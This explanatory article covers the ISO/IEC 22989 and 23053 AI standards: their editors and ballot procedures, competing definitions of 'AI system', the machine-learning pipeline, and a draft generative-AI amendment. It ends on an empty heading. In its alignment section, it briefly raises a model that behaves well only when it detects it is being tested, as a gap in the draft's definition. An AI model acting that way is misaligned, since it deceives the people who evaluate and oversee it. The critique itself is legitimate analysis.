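# The editors of ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 and the AI definitions in those standards

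## Who led the work, and what a project editor decides

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, two international standards on artificial intelligence, in the summer of 2022. ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary with explanations. It is free of charge and meant for people who write other standards and for parties with different interests who need to understand one another (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/IEC 23053 covers machine learning, the methods by which software builds a model from data. It provides a framework for describing a generic AI system that uses machine learning, including the system's components and their functions (ISO/IEC, 2022).

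SC 42 produced both standards. It is the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, and began in 2018. Its members are countries, each represented by a national body, the country's member organisation in ISO or IEC, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the United Kingdom. Asked who had taken part in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, mentioned 35 countries in *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), an interview by ANSI, the American national body.

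Working groups of individual experts, one level down, draft the standards. *Overview of LITD 30*, a guide that India's national body, BIS, wrote for its own experts, lists five of these groups: foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases, and computational approaches. WG 1, the group on foundational standards, wrote both ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053.

### The convenors and the editors

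Paul Cotton of Canada was the convenor of WG 1 while it wrote the two standards. A convenor leads a working group and judges when it has reached consensus. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the members thanked Cotton for convening the group "from its inception through 2024". According to a speaker biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June* (2023), Cotton retired from Microsoft in 2017 after leading its standards work on XML query, web services, HTML5 and cloud computing, and has represented Canada in SC 42 and in JTC 1's subcommittees on database languages and cloud computing.

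Wei Wei of Germany edited ISO/IEC 22989. A project editor keeps the text of one standard and puts the group's decisions into it. The name is common, but ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 24 and 25 May*, from 2022, includes a biography of Wei Wei that mentions the editorship. Wei Wei was then a technical relations executive at IBM Europe and vice-chair of DIN's committee on AI, with more than 28 years in internet services and telecommunications, including some as a lead architect at IBM and Vodafone.

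Milan Patel of the United Kingdom edited ISO/IEC 23053. Patel's biography on the same workshop page does not mention this, and SC 42's 2024 resolutions name Patel as editor only of the standard's first amendment. However, Patel gave a joint talk on the two standards with Cotton and Wei at the workshop. In 2022 Patel was a national standards officer at Microsoft, chaired BSI's committee on AI and contributed to international standards on information security and data privacy. Patel had also long worked on standards for internet and mobile networks.

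Marta Janczarski of Ireland took over from Cotton. SC 42 approved her as convenor of WG 1 for 2025 to 2027 (its resolution spells the name "Janczarki"). In June 2023, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, she was national standards officer for Microsoft Ireland and project editor of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage their AI systems.

So all four had worked for Microsoft or IBM. How much that matters depends on what people in these posts can decide, and on how much they act on behalf of anyone other than the group.

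The country after each name identifies the national body that put the person forward, not the person's nationality or employer. ISO/IEC JTC 1's table of SC 42 officers lists Canada's for Cotton, under the heading "Originating National Body". Once put forward, the person serves the whole group. In its guide for convenors, ISO requires a convenor to be impartial and to represent no ISO member. The votes of October 2024 show this separation between person and country in practice. The United Kingdom objected to six of that week's resolutions, on matters such as new projects and extended deadlines, and in the same week SC 42 re-appointed the British editor without a recorded objection.

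This separation is weaker at the national level. Countries form their positions in mirror committees, national groups that follow an international committee's work. In 2022 Patel chaired the British mirror committee and Wei was vice-chair of the German one, so each helped to lead a committee that comments on SC 42's drafts, including the draft he edited. No source suggests that either of them misused the position, but the overlap means that an editor is not necessarily a neutral clerk.

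At the same meeting, held in Versailles from 7 to 11 October 2024, SC 42 re-appointed Wei to edit the first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 and Patel to edit the first amendment to ISO/IEC 23053. Both amendments concern generative AI. An amendment is a separate document that changes or adds to a published standard without replacing it. It needs its own appointment because the rules define a project as any work meant to lead to a new, amended or revised document (quoted by the Japanese standards organisations, JISC/JSA, 2026). It is unclear whether Wei and Patel had already edited the first working drafts of the original standards, or whether SC 42 has replaced either of them since October 2024.

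### From proposal to publication

The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, and in a supplement with JTC 1's own procedures. ISO and IEC revise them often. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2021* (2021) dates from the year ISO/IEC 22989 went to its main ballot, and ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) from the year of the re-appointments. ISO/IEC (2026) have since issued a 21st edition of the Directives, but ISO (2026) told committees to follow the previous rules until 5 October 2026. New standards and amendments go through the stages in the same order.

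National bodies vote on whether to start a proposed project, and the proposal form already names a prospective editor. In October 2024, SC 42 asked for a twelve-week ballot on a framework for describing machine learning models and backed Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. The request passed despite objections from the United Kingdom and the United States and abstentions from seven countries. An earlier edition of the Directives, published by ISO, set the ordinary threshold at a simple majority of the P-members that vote. P-members are the national bodies that have signed up to participate actively in a committee.

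Once the national bodies approve the project, it goes to a working group, and the experts registered there write the working draft. BIS explains that only these experts have a say at this stage, not their countries. One of the experts was Asif Malik, an enterprise architect who contributed to ISO/IEC 23053 through BSI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June*, he later became an editor of a document on synthetic data.

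The number of people who write can be much smaller than the number who sign up. In its guide, India's national body names four experts who had volunteered for the first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 but says it had no further news of their contributions. It names only one expert, C. Anantaram, who was contributing. For the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, it names three volunteers without further news of their contributions, and Anantaram is again the only one it names as contributing.

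An editor has the most discretion when drafting the text. The editor combines many suggestions into a paragraph, chooses the order of the clauses and notices when a word in clause 5 no longer matches its definition in clause 3. Wording that is already drafted has an advantage over wording that an expert would still have to write. But the editor's preferences count only to the extent that the group adopts them. Defining "AI system" was the group's hardest task. Cotton, Patel and Wei (2022) described many contributions to that definition from experts and national bodies, and they credited none of the wording to an editor.

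The convenor declares when the group has reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, and they do not require unanimity. The convenor must therefore judge whether an objection is substantial and whether the objector is persisting with it. This is probably the widest discretion anyone has in the process. ISO limits it by requiring the convenor to treat all experts' views equally.

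Some decisions are outside the powers of both the editor and the convenor. In October 2024, SC 42 itself voted on a clarified scope for a standard on AI system logging, a new title for a standard on software quality, and a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods that WG 1 was writing. The United Kingdom opposed the extension. If an editor and a convenor need a subcommittee vote to extend a deadline, they can hardly change a standard's scope on their own.

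**Committee draft.** When the working draft is ready, it goes to the national bodies on the committee, who comment on it and may vote. ISO (2024) allow successive committee drafts until the committee reaches consensus on the technical content. The stage codes that ISO use to track projects include one for a committee draft that goes back to the working group and another for a project that the committee deletes. ISO/IEC (2024) opened the committee draft ballot on the first amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 on 21 October 2024, ten days after Patel's re-appointment.

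**Enquiry draft.** The next text is the Draft International Standard, which all ISO members have twelve weeks to vote and comment on. According to ISO, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 22989 is dated June 2021 and is 55 pages long (ISO/IEC, 2021). Three months later, the subcommittee was still reporting progress on the two standards in its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2021). The first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 went through the same ballot in 2025, and voting closed on 18 November (ISO/IEC, 2025).

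If an enquiry ballot fails or is contested, the committee can take the draft back or put a new version to a second enquiry ballot. After a successful enquiry ballot, the project can go straight to publication, unless the committee's leaders want a further eight-week vote on a final draft.

ISO/IEC 23053 came out on 20 June 2022. ISO/IEC 22989 followed in July, about thirteen months after its enquiry draft. The published version is 60 pages, slightly longer than the draft. National bodies can adopt the text as their own after publication. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), came out on 30 September.

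The group's work continues after publication. SC 42 told WG 1 to plan an internal review of ISO/IEC 22989 by its experts, eighteen months before ISO's systematic review in 2027. It also asked its committee manager to consider training project editors in terminology, with ISO 704, the international standard on the principles of terminology work, as one of the materials. Second amendments to both standards are also under way. DIN's *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2* (2025) gives 26 October 2025 as the start date of the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, and ISO/IEC (2025) registered the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 a day later.

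Janczarski's term as convenor ends in the same year as the review. According to JISC/JSA's (2026) summary of the new Directives, a six-week call for candidates comes before the choice of a convenor. If several people stand, the members hold a separate six-week ballot and the candidate with the most votes wins. An acting convenor can fill an unexpected gap for up to six months.

### A disputed definition, as an illustration

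The following case is invented. It shows how a comment travels, and no such exchange need have taken place in WG 1.

Suppose a committee draft defines "training data" as "data used to build a machine learning model". One country's mirror committee objects because it thinks the definition would also cover test data, which developers use to measure a model's performance while they build it. On ISO's comment form, the national body enters the clause number, marks the comment as technical, gives its reason and proposes "data used to set the parameters of a machine learning model" instead.

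The editor goes through the comments from all countries and suggests a response to each, which the working group is free to ignore. The editor suggests accepting this one. At the meeting, an expert from another country points out that some machine learning methods set no parameters in the ordinary sense. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, stores its examples and compares each new case with them. The proposed wording would provide no term for those stored examples.

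Somebody proposes a third version, "data used to train a machine learning model", with a note that test data are separate. The convenor asks whether anyone still objects. The expert from the first country prefers the original proposal but can accept the note. The convenor declares consensus, the group records the comment as accepted with a modification, and the editor changes the entry. The editor may not later go back to an earlier wording, even if he or she preferred it.

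Suppose instead that the first country does not give way. It can raise the comment again at the enquiry stage and vote against the whole draft. If 33 P-members and 7 other national bodies vote and nobody abstains, the draft passes easily with one negative vote. It still passes with ten negative votes, all from P-members, because 23 of the 33 P-members (about 70 per cent) are in favour and the negative votes are exactly a quarter of the 40 cast. If one more P-member votes against it, the draft fails. The 22 P-members in favour are still two-thirds, but 11 negative votes out of 40 is 27.5 per cent, which is over the one-quarter limit.

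A single country therefore cannot veto a definition. To block one, it needs allies in other mirror committees or an argument that persuades the experts before the ballot. Persuading the experts is easier, which is why companies and governments send people to working groups. The editor has no veto either. If the ballot fails over the entry on training data, for example, the editor gets the draft back with the comments, and the group has to reword the entry.

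## How WG 1 defined an AI system

WG 1 spent more time on the entry for "AI system" than on any other part of ISO/IEC 22989. In their 2022 talk, Cotton, Patel and Wei explained that people with different backgrounds saw AI differently. These people contributed definitions from ISO's online terminology database, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the draft of the EU's AI Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and "Oxford", presumably the dictionary.

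In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and sorted their definitions by whether they describe how people build a system, what the system does, or how it does it. Many definitions describe more than one of these. The High-Level Expert Group, for instance, described systems that perceive their environment, interpret the data, reason about it and choose the best action for a given goal. A robotics engineer would probably recognise that description, but someone who builds translation software might not know what counts as the environment.

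### Earlier wordings

ISO/IEC 2382, the general vocabulary of information technology, already defined AI by functions that people associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. This test is awkward because people often stop thinking of a function as intelligent once machines perform it routinely.

In ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness, SC 42 defined AI differently, as the ability of an "engineered system" to gain, process and use knowledge and skills. This definition no longer compares AI with people explicitly, but some of the comparison remains. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on the safety of automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out that the report does not define skills. They add that it describes knowledge as acquired "through experience or education", which attributes human-like properties to a technical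 system.

The published standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), keeps only the words "engineered system" and now defines an AI system by its outputs. It describes an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions to serve "human-defined objectives". WG 1 took its definitions of "automatic" and "inference" from ISO/IEC 2382 with small changes, but did not take the older definition of AI. It kept "knowledge" as a separate term for abstracted and organised information, with a note that the word does not imply any act of understanding.

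The definition mentions methods only in a note. According to the note, an AI system "can use various techniques and approaches" related to AI to develop a model that represents data, knowledge or processes, and can use that model to carry out tasks. Cotton, Patel and Wei described the group's approach as using the main clause for what an AI system does and the note for how it works.

This wording could end an argument between an expert who thinks that AI means machine learning and one who thinks that it includes rules written by hand. They cannot agree on a list of required methods, but both can accept a sentence about methods that a system "can" use. However, the note excludes nothing, since a system that uses none of these techniques still fits the main clause.

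### Why "artificial intelligence" is a field

WG 1 defined "artificial intelligence" separately, as the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". The definition is labelled "discipline", and the introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 confirms that the standard covers AI only in that sense. Under these definitions, a company sells an AI system, and AI is the field its engineers work in.

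Both uses were common before WG 1 chose between them. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) found no generally accepted definition of AI, and noted that some proposals described a science, an art or a study while others described a system. Giving each meaning its own term removes this ambiguity. Defining AI as a field, rather than as a capability, also avoids having to say what intelligence is, because the definition only has to specify what people in the field work on.

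However, the two entries refer to each other. AI is defined as work on AI systems, and the note on AI systems refers to techniques "related to artificial intelligence", so the explanation of which techniques count is circular. The main clause of the AI system definition avoids this problem because it does not use the term AI, but it therefore has to define an AI system by itself.

WG 1 did not keep to the distinction everywhere, and in some entries it still used AI as a name for the machine, as was the older habit. It defined symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, as a form of AI "based on techniques and models", but added in a note that symbolic AI "produces declarative outputs", which a field of research does not do. It defined general AI, by contrast, as a "type of AI system".

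### The OECD's and the Commission's definitions

Cotton, Patel and Wei compared their definition with the OECD's from 2019 and the European Commission's from its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. All three definitions contained the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives", probably because WG 1 had the other two texts among its contributions. The OECD and the EU both later changed their wording. Sun and colleagues trace most definitions in standards and regulations to the OECD's work, and the OECD's definition to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent perceives its environment and acts on it.

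| | WG 1, 2022 | OECD, 2019 | Commission, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Engineered system | Machine-based system | Software |
| Outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions and the like | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions and the like |
| Effect on surroundings | No mention | Influence on real or virtual environments | Influence on the environments it interacts with |
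| Methods | Optional, in a note | Perceiving, building a model, drawing inferences from it | At least one technique from a list |
| Independence | Varying levels of automation | Varying levels of autonomy | No mention |

"Engineered system" is broader than "software" because it includes hardware. It is close to the OECD's "machine-based system", but emphasizes that people designed the system.

WG 1's definition lists almost the same outputs as the Commission's. Both lists include content, which the OECD's lacks, and both are open because they begin with "such as". The only difference is that WG 1 wrote "forecasts" where the Commission wrote "predictions". Elsewhere in the standard, "prediction" means the primary output of an AI system, even if that output doesn't concern the future, as with a translation. WG 1 may have avoided the term because using it to define an AI system would have made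 the definition circular.

WG 1 also left the environment out of its definition of an AI system. The standard keeps the textbook picture of perceiving and acting in its definition of "AI agent", an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment". An AI system does not have to do either, which makes it easier to include software that only produces a document or a score, as well as other software that such a condition could have excluded.

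The definitions differ most in how they treat methods. The Commission required an AI system to use methods listed in an annex under three headings: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The OECD named no particular techniques but described a sequence of steps in which the system perceives an environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options. WG 1's optional note on methods is looser than either.

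### A spam filter, an expert system and a spreadsheet

A spam filter trained on thousands of labelled emails is an AI system under all three definitions. It decides whether to block a message, for an objective set by people. It takes in messages from a virtual environment and applies a learned model to them, as in the OECD's description. It also uses machine learning, which is the first heading on the Commission's list.

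A doctor might write two hundred if-then rules for an expert system that suggests the cause of a fever. The system would learn nothing from data, but it would also pass all three tests. WG 1 has an entry for expert systems that classes them as AI systems, and the Commission's list includes them. The OECD's text allows people to supply the inputs and build the model by hand, so a nurse can type in the symptoms and the doctor's rules can serve as the model.

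The results differ for a spreadsheet in which a shopkeeper multiplies last month's sales by 1.05 to estimate next month's. Read literally, WG 1's definition makes this spreadsheet an AI system, because it is engineered, its output is a forecast and the shopkeeper has set the objective. Even if the note on methods were binding on this point, it would not exclude the spreadsheet, because WG 1 defined a model as any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of, among other things, a system, a process or data. A growth rate of 5 per cent is a very simple mathematical representation of a process.

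It is unclear whether the spreadsheet is an AI system under the OECD's definition. A companion document to the definition described an AI system as having sensors, actuators and an operational logic that connects them. Sun and colleagues discuss a similar case, a program that calculates credit scores. The program has no actuator, the part that acts on the world, so on a strict reading it would not be an AI system by itself. But the OECD let people fill these roles, so the bank employee who refuses the loan can be the actuator. In the same way, the shopkeeper who enters the sales and orders the stock could serve as the spreadsheet's sensor and actuator. People could still reasonably disagree about whether multiplying by a fixed number counts as drawing an inference from a model.

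The Commission's proposal gives a clearer but odd answer. The spreadsheet is not an AI system, because simple multiplication is not on the proposal's list. If the shopkeeper instead fits a straight line to two years of sales, the same spreadsheet uses a statistical approach and becomes an AI system, even though its estimate for next month might be identical.

### Automation, autonomy and heteronomy

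The second note to WG 1's definition describes AI systems as operating "with varying levels of automation". The OECD's sentence is the same except that it ends in "autonomy". ISO/IEC 22989 treats automation and autonomy as different properties.

A system is automated if, "under specified conditions", it "functions without human intervention". It is autonomous if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such outside constraints is heteronomous. An airbag is automated because it inflates without anyone pressing a button, but it is not autonomous because it cannot change what it does. A driverless bus that completes its route without help is also heteronomous as long as the transport company sets the route. It would be autonomous in WG 1's sense if it could switch from carrying passengers to delivering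 parcels without anyone directing it to.

Automation comes in degrees. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the six levels in the standard:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| No automation | The operator has full control |
| Assistance | The system helps the operator |
| Partial automation | The system handles some sub-functions, and an external agent keeps control |
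| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job over a sustained period, and an external agent is ready to take over |
| High automation | The system carries out parts of its mission without outside help |
| Full automation | The system carries out its entire mission without outside help |

The names of WG 1's levels resemble those of the six levels of driving automation, from "no driving automation" to "full driving automation", that ISO (2021) published with the engineering society SAE. The driving levels cover only the control of a motor vehicle on the road, whereas WG 1's levels refer to a "mission" and an "external agent" and so can apply to any system.

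The standard's automation levels measure how much supervision a system needs, not how difficult its work is. A thermostat can be fully automated because it can run a heating system for years without help, while a much more sophisticated medical system may only assist a doctor. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* therefore treats the levels as degrees of supervision and proposes a separate scale for capability, based on properties such as whether a system can learn during operation or modify itself.

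These definitions made it almost unavoidable for WG 1 to replace "autonomy" in the OECD's sentence with "automation", though no published account gives the group's reasons. Under WG 1's definitions, "varying levels of autonomy" would have meant that AI systems are designed to differ in how far they can change their own goals. That would have been false of most AI systems, and it would have fit poorly with the main clause, which refers to objectives that humans define. The OECD was using "autonomy" more broadly, for operation with more or less human involvement, which WG 1 already called "automation".

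In its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, the Bavarian research institute bidt criticizes WG 1's use of "autonomy". It objects that a system autonomous in this sense would choose its own goal, and asks how that goal would relate to the purpose for which people built the system. By contrast, a definition from acatech, the German academy of engineering, refers to a "predetermined goal", and one from NIST, the US standards institute, refers to goals that a human operator or another system assigns.

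Part of this dispute is about words, since much of what acatech and NIST call autonomy is high or full automation in WG 1's vocabulary. The advantage of WG 1's stricter usage is that it stops people from describing a driverless car as though it had aims of its own. But it also means that most "autonomous vehicles" are not autonomous, which few people outside the committee are likely to accept. bidt's question about goals is more substantive. If a system replaces the goal that people gave it, it is unclear whether its outputs still serve human-defined objectives, and therefore whether it is still an AI system. One could answer that people set a more general objective and the system changes only the goals below it, but the definitions do not settle the question.

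### The objection that it covers almost any software

The spreadsheet is an example of a wider problem. Nolte and colleagues argue that the words "human-defined objectives" extend WG 1's definition to any system that follows rules set by people. Carmakers must decide which safety standards apply to a vehicle and be able to justify leaving one out. The term "AI system" does not help them do this if it covers every controller in the car.

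They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. It defines an AI system as one that uses at least one AI model, and an AI model as one that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They read this as covering machine learning and expert systems that draw logical inferences from a knowledge base, but not systems that only apply predefined rules. The spam filter would still be an AI system, but the shopkeeper's multiplication would not. The doctor's two hundred rules would be a hard case, because the answer depends on whether the program reasons with the rules or only looks up the matching one.

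A list of techniques does not necessarily make a definition narrower. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the Commission's proposal would have classed "almost all existing and future software" as AI. The proposal's list included statistics, search and optimisation, which are common in ordinary software. A shorter list would have avoided this, but someone would have had to decide which methods to leave out and revise the list as methods changed.

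The best reply to the objection is that a broad definition does less harm in a vocabulary than in a law. Sun and colleagues argue that the open wording of the OECD's definitions suits a non-binding text but causes difficulties when binding law relies on it. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 22989, which imposes no duties on the shopkeeper. A committee writing a standard on medical AI, for example, can use WG 1's term and limit its own scope to systems that learn from data. If WG 1 had restricted the term to machine learning, a committee that also wanted to cover expert systems would have needed a new term or a conflicting definition.

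This is a good defence of the vocabulary, but it depends on later authors narrowing the scope. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, follow the same definition. An engineer who believes that a simple rule-based controller falls outside those standards therefore needs an argument that does not rest on the definition of an AI system.

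## How ISO/IEC 23053 describes machine learning, and how generative AI is being added

WG 1 kept methods out of the main clause of its AI system definition, but it described one family of methods, machine learning, at length in ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022). According to the standard's introduction, developers build machine learning systems by optimising algorithms, either to fit training data or to increase a reward. The introduction uses words such as "knowledge" and "learning", with a disclaimer that they are not intended to anthropomorphise the software.

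### Task, data, tools and model

The framework divides a machine learning system into four parts: data, software tools, a model and a task. Cotton, Patel and Wei drew these as a chain in their slides for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO / IEC AI Workshop Series*, in which developers use the data and tools to create a model, and the model performs a task that helps to solve a problem.

The task is the kind of output the model has to produce. ISO/IEC 23053 has subclauses on regression (estimating a number), classification (choosing a category), clustering (finding groups that nobody has named in advance), anomaly detection, and dimensionality reduction (describing data with fewer variables), plus one for other tasks.

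Suppose a water company wants to stop its pumps from breaking down. It could use regression to estimate how many days remain until each pump fails, or classification to identify the pumps likely to fail within a week. Both need records of past failures. If the company has almost none, it could use anomaly detection to find pumps with unusual readings, though those pumps are not necessarily failing.

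The model turns an input, such as sensor readings, into an output, such as a risk of failure. The tools are what developers use to make and judge the model: methods of preparing data, learning algorithms, optimisation methods that adjust the numbers inside the model, and metrics that measure its performance. The tools take up about ten pages of the standard, while the subclause on data takes up about one. The standard also covers data in the clause on the pipeline and in an annex with an example of data flow.

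Another clause describes different ways of learning. In supervised learning, every training example is labeled with the right answer. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and reinforcement learning uses rewards. The clause also covers self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data themselves, and transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned on one task to another. Developers of large language models rely on both, so the 2022 text already had some of the vocabulary for generative AI.

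### From pump readings to a retrained model

The pipeline in ISO/IEC 23053 has six steps: data acquisition, data preparation, modelling, verification and validation, model deployment, and operation. Cotton, Patel and Wei's slides include a more detailed diagram for supervised learning, which the water company could follow.

The company first defines the problem as predicting whether a pump will fail within the next seven days. It then acquires data, such as vibration and temperature readings and the repair log. Its engineers remove readings from faulty sensors and combine the rest into one row per pump per week. They use the repair log to label each row by whether the pump failed in the following week. They then divide the labeled rows into three sets.

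The algorithm uses the **training data** to set the numbers inside the model so that its outputs come close to the labels. The engineers might train a decision tree and a neural network this way, then use the **validation data** to choose between them. The chosen model's score on the validation data is probably a little too high, because it may have scored best partly by luck. The engineers therefore measure its performance again on the **test data**, which were not used in training or selection. They should also keep all the weeks before any one breakdown in the same set. Otherwise the model could score well by recognising that breakdown instead of predicting a new one.

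The metric matters as much as the data. Suppose the test data cover 10,000 pump-weeks, of which 200 came just before a breakdown. The model gives 300 warnings, and 150 of them are correct. It has caught three-quarters of the breakdowns, but half of its warnings are false alarms. It classifies 9,800 of the 10,000 weeks correctly, or 98 per cent, but a model that never gives a warning would have the same accuracy.

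After deployment, the model receives **production data**, the live readings from the pumps. These have no labels yet, because nobody knows which pumps will fail. The diagram separates prediction from decision-making. The model may put a pump's risk of failure at 70 per cent, but the company must still decide whether that is high enough to send a technician.

The last arrow in the diagram leads from use back to training. Once the company knows what happened to each pump, it can label the production data and retrain the model. But the right label can be hard to determine. If a technician replaces a worn bearing after a warning, the pump keeps running, and the engineers can't tell from the log whether the warning was right. If they label that week "no failure", they train the next model to ignore worn bearings.

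### The life cycle around the pipeline

ISO/IEC 22989 describes the whole life of an AI system, whether or not it uses machine learning. The pipeline fits inside this life cycle, as the pump project shows:

| Stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | The pump project | Step in ISO/IEC 23053's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | The company sets objectives and requirements and assesses risks | No separate step |
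| Design and development | Engineers choose an approach, then train and compare models | Data acquisition, data preparation, modelling |
| Verification and validation | Engineers check the system with test data | Verification and validation |
| Deployment | Engineers install the model in the control room | Model deployment |
| Operation and monitoring | The model processes live readings, and engineers update it | Operation |
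| Continuous validation | Applies only if the model keeps learning during use | No separate step |
| Re-evaluation | The company compares results with its objectives and refines them | No separate step |
| Retirement | The company disposes of the data and the model | No separate step |

The slides show governance, risk management, security and privacy, and transparency and explainability alongside all these stages. The pipeline has no separate steps for them.

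In both standards, engineers use validation data to choose a model during design and development. They use test data in the next stage, verification and validation. The term "validation data" is confusing because a newcomer would reasonably expect engineers to use it in that later stage.

The framework leaves out what happens before and after the technical work. It does not cover whether a company should predict pump failures at all rather than replace old pumps sooner, or what to do with the data when the system closes down. It also leaves out AI without machine learning, such as a system that follows two hundred rules written by a doctor. Because the framework is descriptive, it sets no minimum standard of performance, so a company could follow every step and still end up with a poor model.

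Generation also doesn't have its own subclause, as some other tasks do. A program that writes a report on a pump does not fit well under regression, classification or clustering.

### What the draft amendment adds to the vocabulary

SC 42 decided to cover generative AI through a first amendment to each standard. At its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, it extended both projects to 36 months and set 26 October 2026 as the publication date, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). It also supported a request to make the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 free, like the standard itself.

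At first the work ran ahead of the new schedule. SC 42 had planned to reach the committee draft stage in October 2025, but ballots for the enquiry stage, which comes after it, opened on 25 August 2025 for both amendments and closed on 17 November. The enquiry draft from ISO/IEC (2025) adds seventeen defined terms and new explanatory text to ISO/IEC 22989.

The draft defines an **AI model** as a model "used in an AI system" and does not require it to be trained. If the shopkeeper's sales spreadsheet is an AI system, the 5 per cent growth rate in it is an AI model.

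**Generative AI system.** WG 1 again defines the field and the system separately. Generative AI is research and development, and a generative AI system is an AI system based on "techniques and models that aim to generate new content". The content can be new information or a new way of expressing existing information from the input, the data used to build the model, or an external repository.

A translation program therefore counts as generative AI because it expresses its input in a new way, while a spam filter doesn't, because it only sorts messages. A mail-merge program that puts customers' names into a form letter is harder to exclude, because the new term relies on the definition of an AI system, which excludes little.

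The draft defines a **foundation model** as an AI model that people can use for, or "readily" adapt to, a wide range of tasks in one or more domains. A model that handles many kinds of medical image could qualify even if it can't do anything outside medicine. A note adds that a foundation model's uses need not involve generative AI. The draft gives no test for how wide the range must be or how easy the model must be to adapt, which would matter if a law used the term. The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

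The draft defines a **large language model** as a machine learning model that encodes how natural language works, has a large number of parameters and supports a variety of language tasks. It sets no minimum number of parameters, which is sensible because any minimum would soon be outdated. The tasks include classification as well as text generation, so a large language model does not have to be generative.

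A **retrieval-augmented generation** system looks up relevant data before it generates its output. For example, a technician might ask a chatbot why pump 14 is vibrating. The software turns the question into keywords or a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches the maintenance manual. It then puts the passages it finds into the model's context window, the text the model can process at one time, together with the question and any standing instructions. The company doesn't have to retrain the model when the manual changes. The draft also says the technique helps mitigate hallucinations, but it does not include "hallucination" among its defined terms.

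The entry for "prompt" is the weakest. The draft defines a prompt as an input that gives "overarching instructions on how to process the input". That fits a standing instruction such as "answer in French and cite the manual", but it fits the technician's question about pump 14 poorly. Most people would call that question a prompt too, and the draft itself mentions a "user prompt" when explaining retrieval.

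Some of the technical entries also need work. The draft defines a token as a unit that a model treats as "semantically meaningful", but tokens are often fragments of words with no meaning of their own. It gives two definitions of "transformer", the type of neural network behind most large language models. The second requires both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output, but many of these models have only a decoder. The entry for foundation models refers to self-supervised learning by the wrong number, 3.3.20, which belongs to large language models. A project editor would normally correct this before publication.

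### Alignment and safety alignment

The draft adds two sentences about alignment to an existing clause of ISO/IEC 22989. It describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". It calls safety alignment "a subset of AI alignment to implement safeguards" within the system and its use.

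The first sentence explains alignment by using the word "aligned", and it doesn't specify which humans it means. If a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot for the largest dose of a drug that they could survive, the customer expects a number, while the pharmacist and the regulator probably expect the chatbot to refuse. Either response would go against someone's expectations, and the draft offers no way to rank them. It also doesn't explain how "human-centric objectives" differ from the "human-defined objectives" in the definition of an AI system.

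The sentence also concerns use and outcomes, not the goals that a model may have acquired in training. A model that behaves well only because it detects that people are testing it would count as aligned as long as the outcomes stayed good. Much alignment research is about this case. If a criminal used a well-behaved model to do harm, that would count as a failure of alignment, though many researchers would call it misuse instead.

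The account of safety alignment leaves open what the safeguards protect against and what counts as a safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous answers clearly qualifies, and training a model to decline dangerous requests probably does too. An emergency stop button on a robot is doubtful, because safety engineers would call it a safeguard but few would call it alignment.

A vocabulary cannot settle whose values should count, but it could state that anyone who uses the term "alignment" should specify whose values they mean. The draft also leaves alignment out of its numbered definitions, so other standards could refer to its explanation but would have no formal entry to import. Leaving it out may be better while the wording is this loose.

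### The shorter amendment and the delay

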